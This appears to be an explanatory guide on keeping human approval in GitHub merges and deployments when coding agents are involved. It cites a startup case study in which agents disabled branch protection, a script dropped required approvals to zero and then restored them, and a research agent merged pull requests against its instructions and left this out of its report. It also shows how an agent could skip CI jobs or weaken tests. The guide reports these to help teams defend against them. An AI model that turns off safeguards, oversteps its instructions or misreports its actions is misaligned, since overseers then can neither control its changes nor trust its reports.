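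By default, an approval remains valid after new commits. A colleague could approve an agent's date fix on Monday, and the agent could add a repair script on Tuesday without losing the approval. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that an attacker could add dangerous code this way just before a merge.

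GitHub has two settings for changes pushed after an approval. One dismisses the approval if the diff has changed since the reviewer gave it. The other keeps older approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. If a pull request needs two approvals, one of them may therefore be for a much earlier version. GitHub describes the second setting as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissing old approvals if a team is worried about unapproved additions.

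The latest-push setting is most useful when people and agents share a branch. If a colleague pushes a correction to Copilot's branch, someone else must approve the result. When Copilot makes the last push, the setting prevents almost no one from approving it.

Dismissing approvals after each new commit takes more of reviewers' time with an agent than with a person, because an agent may answer every comment with a separate commit. Reviewers can avoid some repeat approvals by collecting all the comments before approving the change.

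### Required checks

A team can also block a merge until certain CI checks have passed. This catches many mistakes before anyone has to read the code, but an agent that can edit tests or workflows can influence the result. It might weaken a failing test, or add `if: false` to the job in `test.yml`. GitHub would then skip the job and accept the skipped check as if it had passed. Using `[skip ci]` instead would leave the check pending, which blocks the merge.

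The condition that skips tests on drafts can accidentally cause the same problem. If the trigger lacks `ready_for_review`, marking the draft ready doesn't run the tests. The skipped check still satisfies the rule, so the change can merge untested.

Anyone with write access can also set a check's status through GitHub's API, unless the team accepts results from only one app. Choosing GitHub Actions as that app would block a status posted from a developer's account, but not one from an edited workflow, because that workflow would still report through GitHub Actions. The team therefore has to control changes to workflows.

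### Code owners

A code owner is a person or team whose approval is required for changes to listed files. The tennis team could put the following list in `.github/CODEOWNERS`:

```
/.github/           @tennis-club/platform
*.tf                @tennis-club/platform
/scripts/           @tennis-club/platform
requirements.txt    @tennis-club/platform
AGENTS.md           @tennis-club/platform
CLAUDE.md           @tennis-club/platform
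```

The platform team should contain only people. If it included an account that an agent uses, the agent could supply the approval.

The list doesn't affect merging until the team turns on the rule that requires code owners' reviews. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* warns that ownership is otherwise "advisory only." The training page's sample list contains a mistake. It assigns workflows to a platform team, then ends with a line that assigns every file (`*`) to a core team. GitHub uses the last line that matches a file, so the core team would own the workflows instead of the platform team. The general line should come first.

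The first line of the tennis list also protects the `CODEOWNERS` file. GitHub reads that file from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request. Without that line, though, the agent could remove the owner in one pull request and edit a workflow in the next. The last two lines cover instructions for agents, following GitHub's advice to put Copilot's configuration files under code owners.

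If a file has several owners, one owner's approval is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announced a rule that requires a set number of approvals from particular teams, depending on which files have changed. The tennis team could use it to require two platform approvals for `deploy.yml` and one for other workflows. This rule applies to merges and is separate from the similarly named required reviewers for an environment.

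Code ownership depends on a file's path, so it can't identify every risky change. The tennis list has no owner for `dates.py`. If the agent put the database repair in that file and made it run when the application started, the pull request would need only an ordinary approval.

### Who can bypass the rules

By default, branch protection doesn't apply to repository administrators. An agent with an administrator's credentials could merge without approval, much as Meiklejohn's agent used an override to get past failing tests. Turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes this exemption.

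GitHub's newer system, rulesets, has a list of roles, teams and apps that can bypass the rules. An app that pushes an agent's changes shouldn't be on that list. The team may still want someone who can merge an urgent repair at night, but that person should do so from a separate account that no agent can access.

### The person who asked for the change

If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count an approval on a Copilot cloud agent pull request from the person who asked for the change. Otherwise a developer could ask for a change, approve it and merge it without a colleague seeing it.

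For other agents, the result depends on whose account opens the pull request.

| How the agent submits its work | Author shown on GitHub | Can the developer who requested it supply the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | No |
| An agent using the developer's credentials | The developer | No, because authors can't approve their own pull requests |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, with the default token | `github-actions[bot]` | Presumably yes, because the developer isn't the author |

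The last row is a gap for a team that wants two people to see every change. Requiring two approvals would close it.

On a team of two, the colleague who didn't request a Copilot change has to approve it. This gives every change a second reader, but the change can't be merged while that colleague is on holiday. The two may also spend much of their time reviewing changes from each other's agents.

A developer working alone can't satisfy the rule without another approver. They could bypass it as an administrator or set the required number of approvals to zero. With Copilot, setting it to zero still leaves the developer a chance to read the diff before merging, because Copilot can't mark its draft pull request ready or merge it. But an agent using the developer's own credentials could merge by itself, so the developer would need to hold the deployment for approval instead.

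#### Approvals from workflows

A workflow can also use its own token to approve a pull request. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop these approvals from counting, because a developer could use such an approval to merge a change that nobody else had reviewed. To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub initially let the approvals count unless an administrator changed the setting. A team using agents should check this setting, since an agent that can write workflows could otherwise write one that approves its own change.

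### When approving also deploys

With auto-merge, GitHub merges a pull request as soon as it meets all the requirements. Suppose the developer turns this on for the date fix, a colleague then approves the change at 11:00, and the tests finish at 11:04. GitHub merges the change at 11:04 and `deploy.yml` starts, though the colleague may have expected the developer to choose a quiet moment for the release.

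Auto-merge is particularly dangerous when approvals remain valid after new commits. Suppose a colleague approves the change while the tests are running, and then a test fails. An agent that watches for failures, such as Claude Code with auto-fix turned on, pushes a correction. The tests pass, and GitHub merges and deploys a version that nobody has read. If the team has old approvals dismissed when new commits are pushed, GitHub waits for a new approval before merging.

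Merge queues can also separate approval from the merge. A queue tests each change together with the latest `main` and any pull requests ahead of it, then merges the change if the tests pass. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, someone can click "Merge when ready" before a pull request meets its requirements, and GitHub will add the pull request to the queue once it does. On a branch that uses a queue, `gh pr merge` turns on auto-merge if the required checks haven't passed yet. An agent that can run this command with a developer's credentials could therefore set up a merge that begins when a person approves.

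The tests in the queue can catch conflicts between two agents' changes. If one agent stores bookings in local time and another sends reminders assuming they are in UTC, each change might pass the tests alone, but the two might fail together. But no person reviews the combination unless a test fails. The tennis team would also have to add the `merge_group` trigger to `test.yml`. Otherwise, according to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue would wait for checks that never report.

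Teams that use either feature should tell reviewers that their approval may start a deployment. A reviewer who wants to approve the code but delay its release can leave a comment instead.

### Approvals from Copilot

Copilot also reviews pull requests, and GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it was doing more than one in five code reviews on the site. Its reviews were only comments until September 2026, when GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that they could count as required approvals.

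Every review now includes Copilot's assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't affect merging unless an administrator has turned on Copilot approvals, which are off by default and still in public preview. Enterprises and organizations can forbid them or leave the choice to each repository. Repository administrators can limit them to certain files, such as documentation. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval and Copilot has to review the pull request again.

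With this feature on, a repository that requires one approval may no longer need it to come from a person. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot cloud agent, and it mentions no exception for them in its rules on approvals. So one Copilot agent could presumably write the date fix and another could approve it. A person would still have to mark the draft ready and either merge it or turn on auto-merge, but could do so without reading the code. For a developer working alone, Copilot's approval would meet the requirement even though the developer's own would not.

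GitHub says Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so the attacks Isbarov and colleagues tested through instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` might work here too. Under the tennis team's code owner setup, a person would have to approve any edit to `AGENTS.md` before the merge.

If only Copilot and people can approve, requiring two approvals ensures that at least one comes from a person's account. Requiring approval from code owners ensures the same for the files they own, provided all the owners are people. Microsoft suggests a required workflow that fails unless someone with an ordinary user account has approved. That workflow would also accept an approval that an agent submitted through a person's account.

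As written, Microsoft's workflow runs when someone opens the pull request or pushes to it. This is usually before the approval, so someone would have to rerun the workflow afterwards. The agent could also edit the workflow unless a code owner protects it. For audits after the merge, GitHub announced API fields that identify which reviews came from Copilot (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

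*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. The paper starts from four purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. It claims that agents can serve all four more cheaply and on a much larger scale.

Monperrus also argues that having agents write code while people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with an error that is hard to see in a diff. Reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each review gets more rushed. Monperrus recommends having an independent agent review these changes, and calling in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky.

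The paper relies on earlier research and contains no new experiment. Monperrus reports that AI systems went from resolving 1.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, to more than 70 percent by late 2025. The paper also cites research in which AI review comments were comparable to those of trained people. It estimates that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. It also cites Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford's *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), which found that reviewers at Microsoft seldom caught deep errors in logic.

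This is good evidence that agents are capable programmers and that human review is expensive, but weaker evidence that agents should have the final approval. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a known problem, while a reviewer has to decide whether a change contains an unknown one. The claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code rests on the 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. Monperrus also doesn't argue separately that agents keep the team aware of changes. If bookings go wrong at night, it helps to have someone besides the agent who already knows that the date code changed that afternoon.

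#### Blind spots that agents share

Like the detection job in Agentic Workflows, an agent reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code if both use the same model. Monperrus accepts this risk and suggests using several models or a specialized security reviewer.

*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's own tests of AI reviewers on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of critical bugs, compared with 61.3 percent for the best single-model setup. The pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

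Those figures include no human reviewers, so they don't show that people would do better. They also don't measure whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. But GitHub found that separate runs of the same model could spot different bugs, which counts against Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

Shared blind spots are therefore a good reason to have a different model review the change, but they don't determine whether a person should also approve it. A stronger reason to involve a person is that agents may lack information that isn't in the repository. For example, a colleague might remember correcting 50 bookings by hand last week, and the repair script would now move those bookings to the wrong day. Monperrus keeps human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent can see, but it can be hard to know in advance which changes those are.

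Planted instructions could also mislead both agents. Using two models makes this attack harder, but Monperrus says there is no complete defense against it.

#### Accountability

Another objection is that someone should be answerable for a change that harms customers. Monperrus would keep a named person answerable for regulated code, and argues that ethical questions should be addressed when planning software and when monitoring it after release.

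Accountability alone doesn't make a review more accurate. A reviewer who approves 40 changes in an afternoon is formally responsible for all of them, but may not understand any of them well enough to fix it. Review works better when the reviewer has time to read the change and the authority to reject it. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani describes using agents to sort incoming pull requests, but thinks people haven't become any faster at gaining confidence that a change is right.

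#### Two trusted people

Some teams follow standards that require people to approve changes. One is SLSA, a framework of security levels that software producers can use to show how they protect their code. At the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

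When Copilot opens a pull request, it isn't clear that a human uploaded it. The safest reading is that two people must review it, so requiring only one approval might not be enough. Copilot's approval can't count as one of the two.

SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot," such as a bot that updates packages, but nobody should be able to influence the robot's identity or code alone. A coding agent that takes instructions from whichever developer is using it would be hard to fit into that exception.

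The SLSA standard is meant to prevent one person from changing the software alone. This is the best argument for keeping a human approver, because it doesn't depend on how good AI reviewers become. A developer who can tell one agent what to write and edit the instructions another agent follows when reviewing it effectively controls both sides of the review. A reviewing agent whose configuration the developer couldn't change would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't satisfy SLSA's definition. The standard applies only to teams that claim to meet it, and it doesn't prove that two people catch more bugs than two agents.

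Monperrus's proposal seems reasonable for routine changes such as corrections to documentation, but not for changes to workflows and infrastructure. The paper's exception for high-risk changes would probably cover those.

### The date fix under these rules

Suppose the tennis team has four members, two of them on the platform team. The tennis team requires one approval, reviews from code owners and passing tests before a merge. New commits dismiss earlier approvals, and the rules also apply to administrators. Copilot can approve changes only in `docs/`.

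A developer outside the platform team asks Copilot for the date fix. Its pull request changes `dates.py`, adds `scripts/repair_dates.py` and edits `deploy.yml`. A colleague who isn't on the platform team approves it after checking the time-zone code. GitHub still blocks the merge because the script and the workflow need an owner's approval.

A member of the platform team sees that `deploy.yml` would run the script at every deployment and asks Copilot to remove both changes. Copilot's new commit cancels the first approval. Only `dates.py` now differs from `main`, so either colleague can approve the new version. The merge then deploys only the date fix. The existing bookings are still under the wrong day, and the team can repair them separately by testing a script and running it once.

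If a member of the platform team had asked for the change, the other member would presumably have had to approve the edit to `deploy.yml`. The team therefore needs at least two code owners for its workflows, because a sole owner couldn't use Copilot to change them.

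## Whether an approval shows that a person decided

The tennis team's merge rules count approvals by account. GitHub can check that the approving account has write access and isn't the author's, but it can't detect whether a person clicked "Approve" or an agent submitted the approval with that person's login. Suppose one developer's agent fixes the date bug through the developer's account, and a colleague's agent approves the pull request through the colleague's account. GitHub would show the developer as the author and the colleague as the approver, even if neither had read the change.

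Many agents use people's accounts. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' pull requests in public repositories. Copilot, Devin and Jules worked from bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code worked from the developer's account.

This makes it hard to measure how often agents merge changes. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined 29,585 agent pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of those before the merge. Chung and Hassan treat the other 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided on by themselves. But they identified automated accounts by GitHub's account type and by words such as "bot" or "copilot" in the account's name, so an agent merging through a developer's account would usually count as a person, and the real number could be well above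 21.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi

Finding out what agents did through a person's account requires comparing GitHub's records with the agents' own logs. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) makes this comparison for Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers' financial documents. The company's engineering team consists of Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers.

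Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 expects companies to authorize, test and approve changes to their software. It doesn't require a second person to review each change, but Bashi chose to use approvals by someone other than the change's author as evidence.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and ran the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All these sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection settings. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had an account of its own.

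The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 had a marker such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, and the logs showed that agents opened nearly all such pull requests. A bot that updates packages opened another 63, which Manji left out of the main results.

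Manji searched the saved transcripts of his Claude Code sessions for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts went back only to September 14, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and they covered only Manji's machine.

Manji studied his own team at one company. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyze the data and draft the paper. The counts of merges and approvals come from GitHub's records, so they depend less on his judgment than the explanations of what went wrong do.

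### Checking the evidence for each merge

Bashi's rule was that a change could enter `main`, or a release could enter `production`, only after another account had approved it and a check named `test` had passed. Manji wrote an algorithm to find out whether each merge had this evidence:

1. Find the pull request's head commit, the last commit on its branch before the merge.
2. For every account except the author's, find the latest review before the merge. At least one of these reviews must approve the head commit, and nobody may have dismissed it.
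3. List every run of `test` on the head commit that started before the merge, including reruns. If there are none, the merge fails.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. The merge passes if it has both the approval and the successful run.

If an agent pushes another commit after a colleague approves a pull request, the pull request's page may still show the approval, but the merge fails the check because the approval is for an older commit. A merge also fails if its tests start a minute too late, even if they pass.

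GitHub should already block such merges on a protected branch. Repeating the check afterwards finds merges made while protection was off, or into branches it didn't cover. Checking the whole history took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub's API, so a team could easily run the check every night.

| Period | Merges | Approval of the head commit | `test` passed on the head commit | Both |
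|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3 | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. The tests had nearly always passed, but 264 merges had no approval from another account, and 22 more had approvals only for an earlier commit. In the transition week, the team was meant to follow the rule but made exceptions. Of the 18 merges that failed the check, 14 got an approval afterwards and four never did.

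Once GitHub enforced the rule without interruption, all 263 merges into `main` and three releases into `production` passed. The six failures were merges into other branches, which the rule didn't cover.

Enforcing the rule also required repeated approvals. From September 28 on, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because of later commits, and in 29 cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with `main`. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour during setup to 21.7 hours afterwards. This increase doesn't show how much the rule slowed merging, because in the same weeks the team also changed its tests, began merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog. Merges per week nearly tripled, from 45.4 to 128.8.

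### The 71 approvals

The algorithm can confirm that another account approved a change, but not that a person did. Manji therefore checked whose approval each of the 263 enforced merges into `main` relied on.

| Account that approved | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Only Manji's | An engineer's account | 71 |

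From September 28 to the end of the study, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers. The transcripts show that agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals, including those behind the 71 merges. For 57 of the 71, the pull request also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on the change. In those 57 cases, one agent had helped write the code and another had submitted the only approval, but GitHub recorded one colleague approving another's work.

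Manji made some of the 71 decisions himself and asked a session to submit them. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the change critically. Both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub, and he kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now work out how many decisions he made himself.

The session that approved the 71 changes reviewed the code first, and it mostly used a script that approved a change only if every check on its latest commit had passed. But Bashi can't show that a person with authority accepted each change.

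The 192 merges that relied on an engineer's approval are also uncertain, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and couldn't check whether their agents had submitted those approvals.

Merges are even harder to attribute. Excluding the package bot's merges, Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges from September 28 on. Sessions issued the merge command for 262 of these and turned on auto-merge for 24 more. Agents' one-off scripts made another 24, and Manji found no command for the remaining seven.

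By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to assume the technical lead personally approved these changes, and plans to explain in the audit documents that agents submitted the approvals. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence.

#### How the engineers reviewed

Manji also sent the two engineers a short survey. One described having agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, decided whether to approve and read the final text before posting it. On a scale of 1 to 5, this engineer rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" 3, and the other rated it 4.

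Two people can't represent developers in general, and they may have been less critical because Manji is their manager. But the first engineer's answers describe an approval that doesn't fit a simple split between human and agent approvals. A person made the decision but relied on agents to find the problems, and could have overlooked anything the agents missed.

Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. Rereading a diff after a routine branch update added very little.

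The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes before anyone fixed the figure. Reviewers should put such conditions in a request for changes, not in the text of an approval.

### Merges outside the rule

The merges that lacked evidence had several causes, but in each case an agent or a script was using the permissions of Manji's account.

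Agents turned off branch protection. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session removed it, and nine pull requests were merged before the rule was restored. During an emergency security fix the following week, scripts switched enforcement off before individual merges and restored it immediately after. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch that week matches a settings change in the transcripts. The team had recorded the emergency, so these were deliberate exceptions, but the agents could suspend the rule meant to limit them.

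On October 1, after someone reran a failed job, the merge script checked a summary of the pull request's checks instead of the result of `test` on the latest commit. It recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed `test`, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. GitHub didn't block them because enforcement was off. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on `main`, so the four changes may not have caused the failure.

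The merges that failed the check after October 3 came from a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one before. An engineer had approved all eight pull requests. An agent then merged the top seven, each into the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it, so the agent merged six of the seven with approvals for an older version and before tests had started on the new one. The tests began 8 to 11 minutes later and passed.

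These merges broke no rule, because protection covered only `main` and `production`. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, still had to reach `main` through the last pull request. GitHub dismissed the old approval on that pull request, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests passed before the merge. Checking only the combined change is a reasonable policy, but a team should choose it deliberately. If the team wants evidence for every merge in a stack, it has to protect the working branches too.

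An earlier incident involved an agent that Manji had started only for research. Its instructions were to report back and take no action, but on August 19 it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent's report didn't mention this, and Manji learned of it from a routine query. The rule that GitHub enforced from October would have blocked unapproved merges into `main`, but a research agent using Manji's account could still have merged anything that already had an approval.

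### Corrections that nothing enforced

After incidents like these, the team wrote standing corrections into files for later sessions to read. Manji classified 45 of them from September 21 to October 8, with a model's help and without a second person checking. A technical control fully backed three and partly backed seven, while the other 35 were only instructions.

Instructions influence agents, but unevenly. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,053 instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` with the commits that agents made under them. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in the commits where they applied, and never followed 37.3 percent. These figures are rough because half the instructions applied to three or fewer commits, and only about 71 percent of the measuring scripts checked by hand tested the right thing. Most of the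 instructions also concerned how to write code, tests and documentation, not who may merge changes.

A smaller experiment is closer to Bashi's problem. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents tasks in copies of open-source projects, some of which required a human to do a critical step. No agent left that step to a person in any of the 37 valid runs. When the researchers then told each agent which rule it had broken, only the one using DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected itself, in three of nine cases. The number of runs is small and newer models may do better, but a team would be unwise to rely on a sentence in `AGENTS.md` to keep approvals for people.

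### Giving agents their own accounts

If Bashi's review session had used a separate account, GitHub would have shown that account as the approver of the 71 merged changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner, and says agents shouldn't use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should be limited in scope, temporary, and non-transferable.

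A small team can do part of this in an afternoon. The developer Poehnelt describes creating a GitHub account for a bot, giving it its own SSH key, and configuring the agent's environment so that its commits and pushes use that account. But an SSH key covers only Git operations such as pushes. If a developer is still logged in to GitHub's command-line tool on the same machine, the agent could submit an approval through the developer's account, so that login has to be removed too.

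Some companies prefer to have agents act under the developer's identity. At Descope, which makes login software, an agent called Shuni uses the permissions of the engineer who asked for the change, and that engineer appears as the commit's author. Descope argues that this keeps the engineer accountable and stops the agent from doing anything the engineer couldn't. Both are advantages over a shared bot with broad permissions. But the commit's author field then doesn't show whether Shuni or the engineer wrote the change.

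GitLab, another repository host, records both the agent and the person who started it. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent's token combines that person's identity with a service account (an account for software). A commit then appears as the service account's work on the person's behalf. GitLab's agentic chat on the website and in code editors doesn't work this way, so a team would need to check how each of its agents runs.

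GitHub records similar details for agents it recognizes. Its *Agentic audit log events* lists fields that mark an event as an agent's, identify the session, and name the person who started it. An agent using a developer's ordinary token would presumably appear in the log as the developer.

Since June 2026, a GitHub search for a developer's pull requests has also returned those that Copilot opened for that person (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026), so someone checking approvals should look at the account on each pull request.

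Each agent's separate account needs an owner who can explain the account's permissions and remove it when the work ends. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that access reviews in consumer finance found service accounts with permissions nobody could justify, because the review process was designed as if every account belonged to an employee with a job description.

An AI agent that authors a change can weaken a rule that requires only one approval, because the developer who asked for the change is no longer its author and may be able to approve it.

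### Keeping approvals and settings for people

Separate accounts show which approvals came from agents, but they don't stop those approvals from counting. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore recommends requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners.

People have to keep their approval credentials where agents can't use them. For example, a developer might approve changes only in a browser, while the agent's machine has only the bot's token. An agent that can control that browser could still click "Approve", so the developer should keep it out of the browser too. A note in which an agent writes "approved by the technical lead" is also poor evidence of a human decision, because the agent can write it whether or not anyone approved the change.

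*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests recording the person who approves a deployment separately from the account that carries it out. Bashi could do the same for merges, so that a person decides and an agent merges.

#### Access to protection settings

An agent that can edit protection settings can get around all these rules. In one case at Bashi, a script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later, so checking the settings that afternoon would not have revealed the change.

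GitHub's API returns only the current protection settings, and Bashi's plan didn't include API access to the organization's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. The simplest precaution is to give agents no credential with administrator rights. A team should also log every change to the settings, with the reason, where agents can't edit the log.

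Some agents have their own safeguards. Farrag and Saber (2026) found in *Where Accountability Lives* that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocks several kinds of action by default. These include merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving the agent's own pull request and disabling CI checks. A person can override a block.

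Auto mode is the default in the terminal for several of Anthropic's subscription plans, but not for enterprise accounts or unattended sessions. The list also might not have stopped Bashi's review session, which was approving colleagues' pull requests, not its own.

Farrag and Saber also looked for records showing that a person had checked an agent's work. GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for reviewing and testing AI output, but the documentation for four coding agents and for GitHub's controls described no record of whether anyone had done so. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether it was an approval. The pull request does show the approval, so Manji's algorithm reads its data from there.

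#### What Bashi has tried

Most of Manji's recommendations are proposals. Three days after the study ended, the situation was as follows.

| Remedy | Status at Bashi |
|---|---|
| The merge script reads `test` on the exact commit | In use |
| GitHub enforces approval and tests on `main` and `production` | In use |
| The team checks the evidence for every merge | Manji did this once, for the study |
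| Agents have their own accounts | Planned |
| Only approvals from people count | Planned |
| Only people can change protection settings | Planned |
| The latest push needs approval from someone other than the person who pushed it | Planned |

Bashi therefore provides no evidence on how well separate accounts work or how much time people would spend submitting approvals that agents used to submit for them. Manji mentions one other project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem, but gives no results.

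The tennis team could start by giving its agents an account that can push branches and open pull requests but has no administrator rights, and by removing the developers' own logins from the machines where agents run. Its four members would then approve changes themselves and agree on what an approval means. They might decide, for example, that an approver can let an agent read the tests but must personally read any change to the booking data.

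## Requiring approval before a deployment job runs

Once a change reaches the tennis repository's `main` branch, `deploy.yml` starts within seconds and uses the production cloud key. The team can make that job wait for one more approval by naming an environment in it:

```yaml
jobs:
  deploy:
    environment: production
```

An administrator creates the `production` environment in the repository's settings and stores its rules and secrets there. The workflow file refers to the environment only by name, so an agent can't change the rules by editing files.

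### From merge to approval

GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes what a reviewer does. For the date fix, the whole process would be:

1. Someone merges the fix, and GitHub starts `deploy.yml`.
2. The `deploy` job names `production`, so GitHub holds it and asks the required reviewers for a decision. Jobs in the same workflow that name no environment start as usual.
3. A reviewer opens the run, clicks "Review deployments", selects `production` and can leave a comment.
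4. If the reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy", the job starts once any other rules have passed, and only then can it read the environment's secrets. If the reviewer clicks "Reject", the workflow fails.

None of the job's commands run while it waits for approval, and the job fails if no one approves it within 30 days. If a change is merged on Friday afternoon, the reviewer can wait until Monday to approve its deployment.

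One approval lets every step in the job run. If `deploy.yml` still contained the agent's extra line, the reviewer couldn't approve `terraform apply` without also approving the date-repair script.

### The settings

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists the rules an administrator can set.

| Setting | Effect | Default or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviewers | One of the listed people or teams must approve the job | Up to six people or teams |
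| Wait timer | The job waits for a set time | 1 minute to 30 days |
| Deployment branches and tags | Only listed branches or tags, or only protected branches, can use the environment | No restriction |
| Custom protection rules | An outside service, such as Datadog or ServiceNow, approves or blocks the job | In public preview |
| Prevent self-review | The person who started the deployment can't approve it | Off |
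| Administrator bypass | An administrator can start the job without waiting | On |

One reviewer's approval is enough for a deployment job to run, even if six reviewers are listed, so a team can't require two approvals. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a tennis club's manager, for example, could approve releases without being able to push code.

If nobody acts, a deployment with a wait timer goes ahead when the timer runs out, while one that needs a reviewer's approval doesn't run. The timer gives people a chance to notice a bad merge, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked.

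The "protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if no branch in the repository has a protection rule. At Bashi, scripts switched off branch protection to get changes merged. A script that deleted a repository's only protection rule would also let every branch deploy to the environment. Listing `main` by name avoids this.

GitHub added the administrator bypass in March 2023 for emergencies. To use it, an administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs" and enters a reason. An agent with an administrator's login could do the same, so a team should turn the bypass off or keep that login away from agents. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment environments*, a token with write permission for the repository's administration lets its holder change an environment's rules, including its list of reviewers, so turning the bypass off isn't enough if an agent has such a token.

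#### Private repositories

Many teams with private repositories can't use required reviewers. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* says that on the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers work only in public repositories. Using them in a private repository requires GitHub Enterprise.

GitHub's Pro and Team plans include environments, with their secrets and branch restrictions, for private repositories. GitHub (2025) announced that environments were available in private repositories on all plans, but the current documentation still limits Free users to public ones. A team on the Free plan can check its settings page to see whether environments are available for its private repositories.

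According to the documentation, if a Free user makes a public repository private, GitHub ignores its protection rules and environment secrets. A deployment job that used to wait for approval would then presumably start immediately.

If the tennis team has a private repository on the Team plan, it could replace the push trigger in `deploy.yml` with `workflow_dispatch`, so that someone has to start each deployment by hand. It could also keep the cloud key in an environment that only `main` can use. But by default, anyone with write access can start a workflow, and so can an agent using that person's credentials. GitHub suggests using its workflow execution rules to limit manual starts to maintainers.

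### Deployments that merge approval misses

A rule on `main` controls what enters the branch. It has no effect on a deployment that starts without a merge.

If `deploy.yml` also has a `workflow_dispatch` trigger so that the team can manually redeploy after an outage, an agent with a developer's credentials could start the workflow on its own branch without anyone approving the code. If the job uses the `production` environment, GitHub either makes it wait for a reviewer or refuses to run it because only `main` may deploy.

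An agent can also change the trigger in its own commit, as the first version of the tennis workflow allowed. Some teams try to prevent this with an `if` line that checks the branch name. In the forum thread *Protecting .github/workflows*, a user whose workflow deployed to production pointed out that a malicious pull request could delete that line and deploy without being merged. An environment's branch rule also restricts which branches can deploy, but it is stored in the repository's settings, where a pull request can't change it.

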